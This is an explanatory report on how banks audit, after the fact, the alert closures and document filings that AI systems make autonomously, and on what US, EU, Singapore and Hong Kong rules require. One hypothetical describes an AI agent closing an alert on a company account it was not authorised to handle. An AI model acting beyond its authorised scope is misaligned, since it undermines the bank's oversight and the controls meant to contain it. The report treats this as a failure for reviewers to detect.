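# Auditing Autonomous AI Decisions After the Fact in Bank Transaction Monitoring and Document Classification

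## What after-the-fact review is and where banks let AI decide

In after-the-fact review, people check decisions that have already taken effect. In a bank, it applies to work that software now finishes without anyone approving the result, such as closing an alert about a customer's payments or filing a scanned passport. Reviewers select finished decisions, usually a sample, work through each one again and record whether the software got it right. They use the sample to estimate how often the software is wrong in the decisions nobody reviewed.

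Transaction monitoring means checking customers' payments for signs of money laundering or other crime. The monitoring system raises an alert when it flags activity that needs a look. Document classification means sorting the papers that customers send in. Both involve large volumes of mostly routine cases, which makes them attractive to automate and expensive to check one by one. A decision is autonomous when an AI system makes it and it takes effect without a person approving it first.

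### From an alert to a closure or a report

Suppose a restaurant owner pays €12,000 in cash into her account. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from the Dutch Banking Association, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert when a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. Under such a rule, her deposit would trigger an alert, but a €9,000 deposit would not. In this way, the threshold screens out most payments before any investigation starts. (Banks test the threshold separately by investigating activity that fell just short of it, which they call below-the-line testing.) Some banks let a machine-learning model raise the alerts instead. It scores every customer in its scope and flags those above a cut-off.

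The next step is triage, a quick sorting of alerts into those worth investigating and those with an obvious innocent explanation. Software can already act alone here. Once a bank's analysts have worked through enough alerts, the bank can train a model on the outcomes to estimate the probability that a new alert is a true hit. The bank then sets a threshold, and the software closes alerts that score below it, so an alert about the restaurant owner's cash could be closed without anyone asking where the money came from. According to the Dutch Banking Association, this auto-closure rests on a statistical argument that the chance of such an alert ending in a report to the authorities is below a set value.

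If the alert is not closed at triage, an analyst investigates it. According to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, the analyst gathers the customer's identity file, account history, counterparties, device and login data and previous alerts, and then writes down the reasons for the outcome. The outcome is closure, further escalation or a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank must file when it suspects crime. Banks in Britain file SARs with the National Crime Agency, and banks in the Netherlands file them with the Financial Intelligence Unit.

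An AI agent can take over this stage too. An agent is a program that carries out a task of several steps by itself, fetching what it needs along the way. It can gather the information, write up the reasons and issue the decision. For each closure, the agent leaves a written account that a later reviewer can compare with the records, whereas a triage model leaves a score and perhaps a list of the features that raised or lowered it.

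The Dutch Banking Association states in a white paper that decisions to file a report currently involve meaningful human intervention by analysts, whether a rule or a model raised the alert. (Until July 2027, Dutch banks report "unusual" rather than "suspicious" activity; the white paper treats the two alike.) But closing an alert is a decision not to file, and the same white paper describes models that close alerts with no analyst involved.

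### From receipt of a document to its filing

Processing a document takes fewer steps. Suppose the bank asks the restaurant owner for an extract from the company register and she uploads a photograph of it. Software turns the image into text and assigns the document to a class, such as register extract, passport, proof of address or tax form. It then extracts the details required for that class, such as the directors' names and the date of issue, and files everything in the customer's record. The class can determine who may open the document, how long the bank keeps it and whether the bank continues to request it.

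Software can decide alone at each of these steps. As with alerts, a bank can set a confidence threshold, accept documents that score above it automatically and send the rest to a clerk. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* gives an example of the extraction step, in which a universal bank built a generative-AI tool for its know-your-customer files, the records of who a customer is and who owns it. The bank divided the job into more than 50 policy questions and 300 subtasks, and more than 50 analysts tried the tool over four weeks. McKinsey, a consultancy that works on such projects, gives no error rate for it.

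Filing mistakes can affect monitoring. If the register extract is filed with the proofs of address, the customer record may still show a former owner as the current one, and an analyst who opens an alert months later will not find the document that would have explained the alert.

### Approval, live supervision and review afterwards

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* describes an example from FIS, a supplier of banking software, available to any US bank as of October 2026. The agent assembles the evidence on an alert and recommends an outcome, but no case can close until an analyst confirms it. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the product, compared its present workflow with what it expects of the agent, and projects that the agent will cut the time for triage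 by more than 90 per cent and the time for deeper investigations by about 98 per cent. If the second projection holds, an analyst will sign off an investigation in a fiftieth of the time it used to take, and the approval will probably rest on little more than the agent's own summary.

Under live supervision, people monitor measures such as the number of closures per hour or the share of alerts escalated, and can stop the system, but they don't approve individual decisions. This works well against failures that affect many decisions at once, such as a broken data feed that makes every customer look harmless. It is poor at catching a low, steady rate of wrong closures, because errors that have been present from the start don't cause a change in the totals.

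Many organisations that run agents also lack the means for it. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, not only bankers. About 65 per cent said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52 per cent had live monitoring on most or all of their agents. Only 6 per cent could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of them. Among organisations in that 6 per cent that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 per cent said they stopped every such action before it took effect, so even in this group a fair number probably had errors to find and correct afterwards.

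After-the-fact review lets an AI decision stand and checks later whether it was right. People review only a sample of cases, so they can investigate each one properly. The drawback is delay. If the AI wrongly closed a case, the customer keeps transacting and the suspicion goes unreported in the time before the review.

Some in the industry expect more work to move this way. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, at which the rise of agentic AI raised doubts about the idea of a "human in the loop". Several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems produce, since tracing how a complex model turns inputs into outputs was becoming untenable. McKinsey goes further, advising banks to reserve manual work for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically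 less than 15 to 20 per cent of the total, and to check samples of the agents' output.

A bank can use different arrangements for different decisions. In the practice the Dutch Banking Association describes, analysts are involved in every filing, and alerts that models have closed are checked at random.

### Quality control, quality assurance and independent testing

Banks had terms for checking work before AI did any of it. Usage varies among banks, but the distinctions below are common. They build on the "three lines" that banks use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the business and operations staff who do the work, the second is compliance and risk management, and the third is internal audit.

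| Check | When | What the checker looks at | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Before the decision is final | A single case, which the checker can still send back | The team that handles the alerts or documents (first line) |
| Quality assurance | After the decision has taken effect | A sample of finished cases and the error rate it implies | A separate team in operations, or compliance (first or second line) |
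| Independent testing | At intervals | The whole programme, including whether the quality assurance works | Internal audit (third line) or an outside firm |

After-the-fact review of autonomous decisions is part of quality assurance. The Dutch Banking Association assigns random checks on auto-closed alerts to teams in both the first and second lines. Independence, in the last row, means that the testers don't run the system or report to the people who do. They also should not have designed the sampling plan, because they would then be checking their own work.

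When a model closes an alert automatically, the quality assurance reviewer who samples it is the first person to see it. If the sample misses the alert, a person may never see it. With alerts closed by analysts, a senior colleague can review a draft decision and send it back, and later sampling adds a further opinion on a case that at least one person has already studied.

Labels can also mislead. McKinsey recommends putting a "QA agent" in every group of AI agents to check that the others' work meets the required standard. Software does this check, and if it happens before the case is final, it is quality control. When a bank says that all its automated cases go through QA, an assessor should ask whether a person does the checking and whether it happens after the decision has taken effect.

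### Wrong closures and needless escalations

The system can err by escalating an innocent customer's alert to an analyst or by closing an alert that should have been investigated. Needless escalations waste money and sometimes trouble the customer with questions, but the bank routinely discovers them when an analyst opens the case and finds nothing wrong. Wrong closures don't come to light this way, because no analyst investigates the alert and its file looks exactly like that of a correct closure.

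The figures a bank routinely collects do not show how many alerts its model wrongly closes. FIS cites an estimate from the research firm Datos Insights (2023) that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts across the industry are false positives. In an invented example consistent with that estimate, a bank has 10,000 alerts in a month, of which 750 deserve investigation. Its model closes 6,000 alerts, 60 of them wrongly, and sends the other 4,000 to analysts, who find 690 that deserve investigation and 3,310 that do not. If 990 alerts had deserved investigation and the model had wrongly closed 300, five times as many, the analysts would still have received 4,000 and found 690, so all the bank's routine figures would have been the same.

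The example also shows that an error rate means little without knowing which alerts it is a percentage of. In the first version, the 60 wrong closures are 0.6 per cent of all alerts, 1 per cent of closed alerts and 8 per cent of the alerts that deserved investigation. All three rates are correct, and a vendor and a supervisor might well choose different ones.

The Dutch Banking Association makes the same point in terms of precision and recall. Precision, the share of alerts passed to analysts that were worth investigating, is usually the only measure a bank can take directly once a model is in use. Recall is the share of all cases worth investigating that the model passed on. The bank can only estimate it, either by sampling below the cut-off or by extrapolating from how the hit rate falls as scores get lower. A bank may also discover a wrong closure by chance, through a later alert on the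 same customer or a request from the police. Such discoveries are late and cover only customers who drew attention in some other way, so someone has to check the closed alerts to estimate the rate of wrong closures.

Document classification has the same asymmetry. Anyone who opens the passport folder will notice a gas bill in it, but a passport misfiled with the gas bills stays lost until somebody searches there.

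### What banks have put into service

The clearest public candidate for an autonomous investigator is an agent at Starling, a British bank that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined £28,959,426 in 2024 over its financial-crime controls. The Paypers reports that by autumn 2026 Starling had deployed the agent, which takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling built the agent into its own core banking engine, so the agent reads account data directly without waiting for other systems to deliver it.

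Starling has not published the extent to which people review the agent's decisions, the number of alerts, the false-positive rate or how long investigations used to take. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agent's closures take effect at once or wait for someone to confirm them. The 17-second figure does not show how many of the closures are correct.

Other banks describe a more modest use of AI. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, claims agents halve the time needed to research alerts on fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* (The Tribune) reports similar figures, which McKinsey published in October 2026. McKinsey thinks agents could reduce the human effort in these investigations by 30 to 50 per cent, and says it has seen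 banks cut processing time by more than 40 per cent. It also found the agents' reports more complete than the analysts' when measured against set checklists. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

In that McKinsey report, people still make the decisions. Hans-Georg Beyer of Commerzbank says in it that "all judgments remain with our team". McKinsey also estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an agent network may have to be devoted to quality assurance and traceability, a large overhead for a technology that banks buy to save labour.

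### The "2 per cent" figure

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms' use of AI for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 21 November 2024. The 118 respondents included 50 UK banks and 18 international banks; the rest included insurers, lenders and investment firms. They reported that 55 per cent of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 2 per cent figure is often cited to show that full autonomy is rare in finance, but it covers every business area from IT to insurance and does not measure autonomy in money-laundering alerts specifically.

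It may also miss much of the auto-closure. The survey classed 24 per cent of the use cases with automated decisions as "semi-autonomous", meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to people. A triage model that closes low-scoring alerts and passes on the rest fits that description fairly well, and a bank could in good faith have classed it that way.

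The newer edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also has a 2 per cent figure. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 80 per cent of respondents already deploy AI agents and 2 per cent deploy agents with broad autonomy. This figure counts firms rather than use cases and covers only agents, so its match with the earlier 2 per cent does not show that autonomy stood still for two years. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) dates the survey to 26 October 2026 and notes that 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full questionnaire, on which most detailed findings rest. If the 2 per cent is among those findings, it represents about two firms.

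Surveys with looser questions produce much higher figures. EY found that 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* reports that 13 per cent of Hong Kong financial institutions had implemented agentic AI of any sort by mid-2026 and that another 56 per cent planned to. None of these figures measures the number of decisions AI makes, since a triage model counts as one use case at one firm however many alerts it closes in a year.

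## What law and supervisors ask of the review

The binding rules on money laundering predate the software that now closes alerts, and most do not mention it. They require a bank to report suspicions and have its compliance programme tested, but they leave the bank to make sure that alerts were closed correctly. Most of what supervisors have written about AI is guidance. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but examiners use guidance to decide where to look, and they can act on any breach they find.

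### Binding duties in the United States

A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve the proceeds of crime, are designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US anti-money-laundering statute) or have no apparent lawful purpose. Under 31 CFR 1020.320, the bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may require a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

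The words "reason to suspect" matter for auto-closure because a bank with warning signs in its own records will struggle to defend itself by pointing out that no employee read them. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) states that AI does not change a bank's legal duties or the standard for a violation, and that errors in handling alerts may breach the Bank Secrecy Act.

The rule does not require a person to approve a closure. It also does not require a bank to record why it decided not to file. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, and the banking agencies confirmed this in joint answers to frequently asked questions in October 2025. Reviewers still need the reasons in practice, because they can do little with a closure that has none attached.

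Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme that includes internal controls, training, a responsible officer and independent testing. Bank staff who are independent of the work being tested may do the testing, or the bank may hire an outside party. An operations or compliance team's routine sampling of auto-closed alerts is an internal control, so it cannot also serve as the independent test.

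New York goes further for banks that hold a state charter or licence. Part 504 of its financial regulations requires end-to-end testing of the transaction-monitoring programme before and after it goes live, including the data feeds, detection logic and output. Reviewing only closed alerts would therefore not meet the requirement. The board or a senior officer must also certify compliance every year.

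### The FFIEC manual on samples and frequency

US banking supervisors agree on common procedures through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Its manual on the Bank Secrecy Act sets out how examiners should inspect a bank, so banks read it closely, although it creates no duties of its own.

The manual notes that no regulation sets an interval for independent testing. It gives every 12 to 18 months as an example and adds that a bank may test when its risk profile, systems, compliance staff or processes change significantly. Switching on a model that closes alerts by itself is surely such a change, so a bank that does it a month after its last test has good reason not to wait another year for the next.

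The manual directs examiners to choose what to test based on the bank's risks, earlier examinations and its auditors' findings. It does not specify how many alerts examiners or the bank's own reviewers should open.

The manual also treats the decision to file a SAR as a matter of judgement. It tells examiners to focus on whether the bank's decision-making process is effective, and not to criticise a bank for failing to file unless the failure is significant or shows bad faith. This guidance was written with human analysts in mind, whose mistakes differ from one case to the next. A model repeats its mistake on every alert it cannot distinguish from the first, so one wrong closure in a sample may mean there are hundreds more, and a bank that corrects only that case may leave a significant failure in place.

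On 1 February 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began using streamlined examination procedures for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. Examiners may now rely more heavily on a bank's independent testing where it is satisfactory. The OCC justified the change by the generally low money-laundering risk at community banks (*US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Announces Additional Actions*, 2025). The independent test now matters more for a small bank that closes alerts automatically, because examiners may look at fewer alerts themselves.

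The programme rule may also change. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a proposal on anti-money-laundering programme requirements under 7 April, but no final version as of 13 November. The existing duty to test remains in force until a final version is issued.

### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

For fifteen years American banks based their model checks on the supervisory letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance also supersedes SR 21-8, the 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems, so bank review procedures that cite either older letter are out of date.

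The new text is explicitly non-binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, but they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its scope covers only part of a typical alert process. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This includes a triage model that estimates the probability of a true hit, but not a deterministic rule, such as one that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it too new and too quick to change. An agent that investigates the alerts passed on by the triage model therefore falls under a different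 regime from that model. In document processing, a conventional classifier that scores each page against a list of classes probably counts as a model, but a generative tool that extracts directors' names does not.

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote, but add there that a bank's existing risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The parallel bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

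Under the principles, banks generally validate models in scope before first use. If a bank has to start sooner, the agencies describe limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely as sound practice. Turning on auto-closure and using after-the-fact sampling to find out whether it works would be hard to reconcile with this, because the sampling would be replacing validation.

The agencies also describe "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For a credit model, a bank can check whether borrowers repaid or defaulted. But it rarely learns whether a model was right to close an alert, so it can do outcomes analysis on closures by reviewing them after the fact, although the guidance never mentions auto-closure.

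A further principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Standing is easy to overlook. A skilled review team that is separate from operations can still lack it if its findings go into a monthly report and nobody has to act on them by raising or lowering the threshold.

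### The OCC's framework for examiners

Seven months later the OCC addressed the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. It published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 through Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers the agents banks already use. In the text, the OCC (2026) groups sixteen components under six pillars:

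- Purpose: the actions the system may take.
- Risk: the consequences if its output or action is unfit for that purpose.
- Control: the safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who answers for its use.
- Resilience: the bank's ability to detect, contain and put right a failure while critical work continues.
- Assurance: the evidence that the controls keep working, through testing, documentation, vendor management and internal audit.

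After-the-fact review belongs mainly to assurance. It also serves resilience, because a bank can't put right a wrong closure it has not detected.

The OCC's framework creates no new expectations. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC says it sets no enforceable standard and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A consultant who presents the framework's sixteen components as a compliance checklist goes beyond the text.

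Another rule limits how examiners can act on a weakness they find. According to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the FDIC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address, only for an actual violation of banking or related law or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Sampling too few closed alerts would rarely qualify by itself. If the bank failed to report a run of reportable activity because its sample was too small, the missing SARs could be violations, and the examiner would have grounds for a finding independent of the AI framework.

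### Where alert closure falls in the OCC's tiers

The OCC offers examiners an illustrative scheme of four risk tiers based on seven factors. Steptoe lists them as the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance. "AML alert disposition" is one of the examples for Tier 2, the second highest.

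The Tier 2 profile, as Crowell & Moring reproduce it, includes a "human-on-the-loop", a person who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC contrasts this with a "human-in-the-loop", who reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. Its example thus allows an agent to close alerts without prior approval. However, a team that samples last month's closed alerts is not monitoring the system as it runs and cannot intervene in time, so a bank that wanted to match the Tier 2 profile would need live supervision as well as after-the-fact review.

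Some banks' agents might belong a tier higher, in Tier 1. The OCC describes Tier 1 uses as direct actions with low or no reversibility, high impact and at least partial autonomy, such as autonomous payments. A bank would probably argue that closing an alert is reversible because it can reopen the alert at any time. An examiner looking at alerts on large cross-border payments might disagree, because the bank cannot recall money that has left the country in the meantime.

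Document classification is not among the examples. The closest is a tool that summarises documents for credit memos, which the OCC puts in Tier 3 with mandatory human approval. Software that files passports on its own has no such approval, and it is excluded from Tier 4 because it handles customer data. It makes sense to choose the tier by what the classification triggers. If it only determines which folder a scan goes into, the consequences are small and usually reversible. If it also marks a customer's owner as verified, the case for Tier 2 is much stronger.

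According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier.

### Human oversight, records and assurance

The OCC is sceptical of oversight that exists only on paper, for which Crowell & Moring quote the phrase "a nominal click". A reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or change an action, or to halt the system. Greenberg Traurig report the OCC's warning that high-volume approvals and monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene can both undermine oversight.

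An analyst who approves 400 closures a day meets the definition of a human-in-the-loop but may catch fewer errors than a colleague who properly investigates 20 of them a week later. The OCC's criteria would count against the analyst's approval, but they would not make the later review count as prior approval. A bank that needs prior approval therefore has to give its approvers enough time.

Under the framework, reviewers should also check whether the agent stayed within its authority. The OCC suggests that a bank state an agent's purpose in testable terms, separating the actions the agent may take alone from those that call for approval, abstention or escalation. According to Mayer Brown, activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if its result looks sensible. Suppose a bank has authorised its agent to close alerts on personal accounts only, but the agent closes one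 on a company account, and the reviewer agrees that the payment was innocent. If the review form records only whether the closure was right, the case passes and the bank doesn't notice that the agent exceeded its authority.

To catch such a case, the reviewer needs a record of what the agent did and what it was allowed to do at the time. National Law Review's analysis, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, lists records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the framework's considerations, along with procedures to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions. Crowell & Moring add that a bank may need records of approvals and interventions to show that human oversight was effective.

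The OCC says that consequential, rapidly changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more substantial audits. Steptoe adds that a one-off validation may be insufficient where outputs vary from run to run or a vendor alters the underlying model. Both points favour continuous sampling over a yearly review, since the agent that closed alerts in March may not be quite the same in September. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), when something has gone wrong for customers, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have the remedy independently verified. The OCC wrote that passage about customer remediation, but the same logic applies to a look-back on wrongly closed alerts.

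The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own AI framework for examiners of state-chartered institutions.

### The European Union

The European Union has the most direct rule on the subject. Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, expressly allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions.

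The first is that the system may use only data that the bank obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. That chapter covers transaction monitoring, so account history should qualify. Device and login data, which some investigation tools also use, are less certain to qualify if the bank collected them for another purpose, such as fraud prevention.

The second condition requires "meaningful human intervention" in certain decisions to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer. Finally, the customer must be able to obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless the matter concerns a report of suspicion.

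Closing an alert is not on the list, so on a plain reading a bank may let software close the alert about the restaurant owner's €12,000 and check a sample of such closures later. But some banks use the results of alerts in a customer's risk rating. If a string of automatic closures lowers the owner's rating, and the lower rating means fewer checks, the software has decreased the extent of due diligence and a person has to intervene. Sampling would not be enough, because the condition applies to every such decision and a sample leaves most of them unreviewed.

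The same test applies to documents. Software may sort the owner's register extract without human involvement. But if it rejects the extract as unreadable and the bank refuses the account on that ground alone, the software has taken a listed decision.

A bank must also report its suspicions to the national Financial Intelligence Unit and have an independent audit function or an external expert test its controls. Reviewing closures after the fact supports both duties but does not replace either.

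Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds little for closed alerts. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and closing an alert changes nothing for the customer. The article would matter if the bank blocked her account or turned her away, and the bank couldn't avoid it by having a person rubber-stamp the software's output. In their guidelines on the article, Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, much as the OCC does.

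The AI Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not normally apply to transaction monitoring or document classification. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but not banks' monitoring for money laundering. Its recitals give sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, which can keep a system out of the high-risk group even in a sensitive area.

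### Singapore and Hong Kong

Both Asian centres combine binding general rules on money laundering with softer principles specific to AI. Singapore law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and Notice 626 of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) requires them to have an independent audit function that regularly assesses their controls.

MAS's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency address after-the-fact review more directly. One of them is that firms should regularly review AI-driven decisions so that models behave as designed and intended. This effectively endorses after-the-fact review but does not specify how many decisions to review or how often. In November 2025 MAS proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk management, under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its materiality, and match testing, human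 oversight and monitoring to the rating. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) set out high-level principles on AI in 2019. They make the board and senior management accountable for AI-driven decisions and call for audit logs, validation before launch, and periodic review and monitoring afterwards. In 2024 the HKMA asked banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stages of deploying generative AI in customer-facing applications. These would not normally include an agent working through alerts in the back office. The HKMA also urged banks that year to study how AI could improve their monitoring for suspicious activity.

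Its guideline on money laundering has more weight. Breaching it is not in itself an offence, but a court can take the breach into account. The guideline calls for independent review of a bank's systems, including those for reporting suspicious transactions. How often and how extensively they are reviewed should fit the bank's size and risks.

### Whether any supervisor prescribes a sample size

None of the instruments described above prescribes how many decisions a bank should review or what error rate it may tolerate. SR 26-2 refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds", which the bank sets for itself, and the FFIEC manual, the OCC's framework, the European Regulation and the two Asian authorities' principles contain no figure either. A bank that operates in other jurisdictions would still have to check the local rules.

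A supervisor can set binding terms for a single bank on points that the general rules leave open. Mondaq's *OCC Settles With Bank Over Alleged BSA/AML Violations* describes an October 2025 agreement that requires a Florida bank to audit its anti-money-laundering programme every year, although no regulation sets an annual interval. Anyone assessing a bank should therefore ask for its agreements and orders before relying on the general rules.

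The FFIEC has published sample sizes and error limits for examiners who check the mortgage data that US lenders must disclose. For 501 to 100,000 entries, the full sample is 79, and the error limit for any one data field is about 5 per cent. Nobody has fixed a tolerable rate of wrongly closed alerts. One reason is probably that two competent analysts can disagree about whether an alert deserved investigation, whereas a mortgage entry can simply be checked against the loan file.

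A bank therefore has to choose its own figures and be able to defend them. If a vendor calls a 5 per cent sample the regulatory standard, the bank should ask which regulation sets it.

In the table, "alone" means without prior approval, live monitoring or pre-launch testing. For guidance, the answers show what would be consistent with the text, because a bank may lawfully depart from it.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Binding? | Can after-the-fact review alone suffice? |
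|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SAR rule | Yes | The rule does not require approval of closures, but the bank remains liable for reports it should have filed |
| United States | Programme rule on independent testing | Yes | No; the bank also needs a separate independent test |
| United States | FFIEC manual | No; written for examiners | The manual does not settle the point |
| United States | SR 26-2 | No | No for models in scope, which generally need validation before use; agents are out of scope |
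| United States (OCC banks) | Bulletin 2026-54 | No; written for examiners | Probably not for alerts, because the Tier 2 profile includes active monitoring |
| New York | Part 504 | Yes, for state-chartered or licensed banks | No; the bank must also test before launch |
| European Union | Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | Yes, from 10 July 2027 | Apparently yes for closing an alert or sorting a document; no for decisions on the relationship or the extent of due diligence |
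| European Union | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Usually yes for closures; generally no where a solely automated decision significantly affects the customer |
| European Union | AI Act | Yes | The high-risk oversight rules do not normally reach either use |
| Singapore | Notice 626 | Yes | No; the bank also needs an independent audit function |
| Singapore | MAS principles of 2018 | No | The principles call for regular review and leave its form open |
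| Hong Kong | HKMA principles of 2019 | No | No; they also call for validation before launch |
| Hong Kong | HKMA money-laundering guideline | Partly; courts can consider a breach | No; the bank also needs independent review of its systems |

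## Deciding which decisions can wait for review, and what to record

The rules leave banks much discretion over where software may act alone. Four questions can help them decide: how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether the bank could undo it, how soon someone would notice the error, and whether a legal deadline could pass before then. The OCC also ranks AI uses by harm and reversibility. Banks need to consider timing separately here because after-the-fact review happens only once the software has acted.

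The table applies these questions to five common decisions. The answers are judgements, and no supervisor prescribes them.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the bank undo it? | How an error comes to light | Deadline | Can review wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a low-risk alert | A suspicion goes unreported | It can reopen the alert, but not recall money that has left | Seldom, unless someone reviews the closure | The time limit for a SAR may be running | Yes, if reviewers look soon enough |
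| Escalating an alert | An analyst wastes time | Yes, by closing the case | An analyst opens the case and finds nothing | The case may wait in a queue while a SAR falls due | Yes; the investigation is itself the review |
| Filing a SAR | The authorities receive an unfounded or faulty report on a customer | It can send a correction, but the authorities may already have acted | Seldom | In the US, 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | No |
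| Blocking an account | The customer cannot pay rent or wages | It can unblock the account, but not undo missed payments | The customer complains | Sanctions law may demand an immediate freeze | No, except for a short emergency hold |
| Labelling an identity document | A passport goes missing, or an unchecked customer counts as verified | Usually, by changing the label | Someone looks for the document | Seldom urgent | Yes, if the label triggers nothing else |

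The deadline for reporting suspicious activity should determine how often people review closed alerts, because a US bank cannot count on the deadline running only from when a reviewer notices the suspicious facts. If reviewers sample March's closures in the first week of April and take three weeks to review them, an alert closed on 1 March waits almost two months. If they sample weekly and finish each sample within a week, the longest wait is about two weeks.

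A suspicious activity report (SAR) fails the tests even though a month is plenty of time for a person to read it. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, so the person best placed to point out a mistake never learns that the report exists.

Blocking an account calls for caution because the harm has begun by the time the customer notices, even if they notice at once. Releasing a block calls for the same caution because the money may leave within minutes. Greenberg Traurig lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may get closer attention from OCC examiners.

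A system that closes low-risk alerts is not necessarily low-risk itself, because it may close thousands of them. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), which adds no new requirements, describes three impact levels. AI for transaction monitoring that acts with little real-time human intervention fits the highest level, for which the regulator suggests senior approval, independent validation and a manual fallback.

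Requiring approval for everything would be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint controls. The advice is sensible, though MongoDB gains when banks automate more.

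### How accurate the systems are in published tests

A bank also needs to know how often an AI wrongly closes alerts. Published tests offer only rough guidance, because most use synthetic data or measure something else.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, had language models sort alerts into "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate". Their main data set contains 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, generated from a statistical model of the bank Spar Nord's confidential data. They also used a simulator that plants laundering patterns among invented payments. Their full system retrieves evidence for each alert and requires the model to cite it. A checker then sends back answers with invented citations or wrong amounts, and another step changes some facts to test whether the decision changes as it should.

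The full system reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.62 for escalation. Its precision was 0.53, so nearly half of its escalations were unnecessary. Its recall was 0.75, so it failed to escalate a quarter of the alerts that needed it. A language model without the retrieved evidence had an F1 score of 0.41, and a simple threshold rule scored 0.29.

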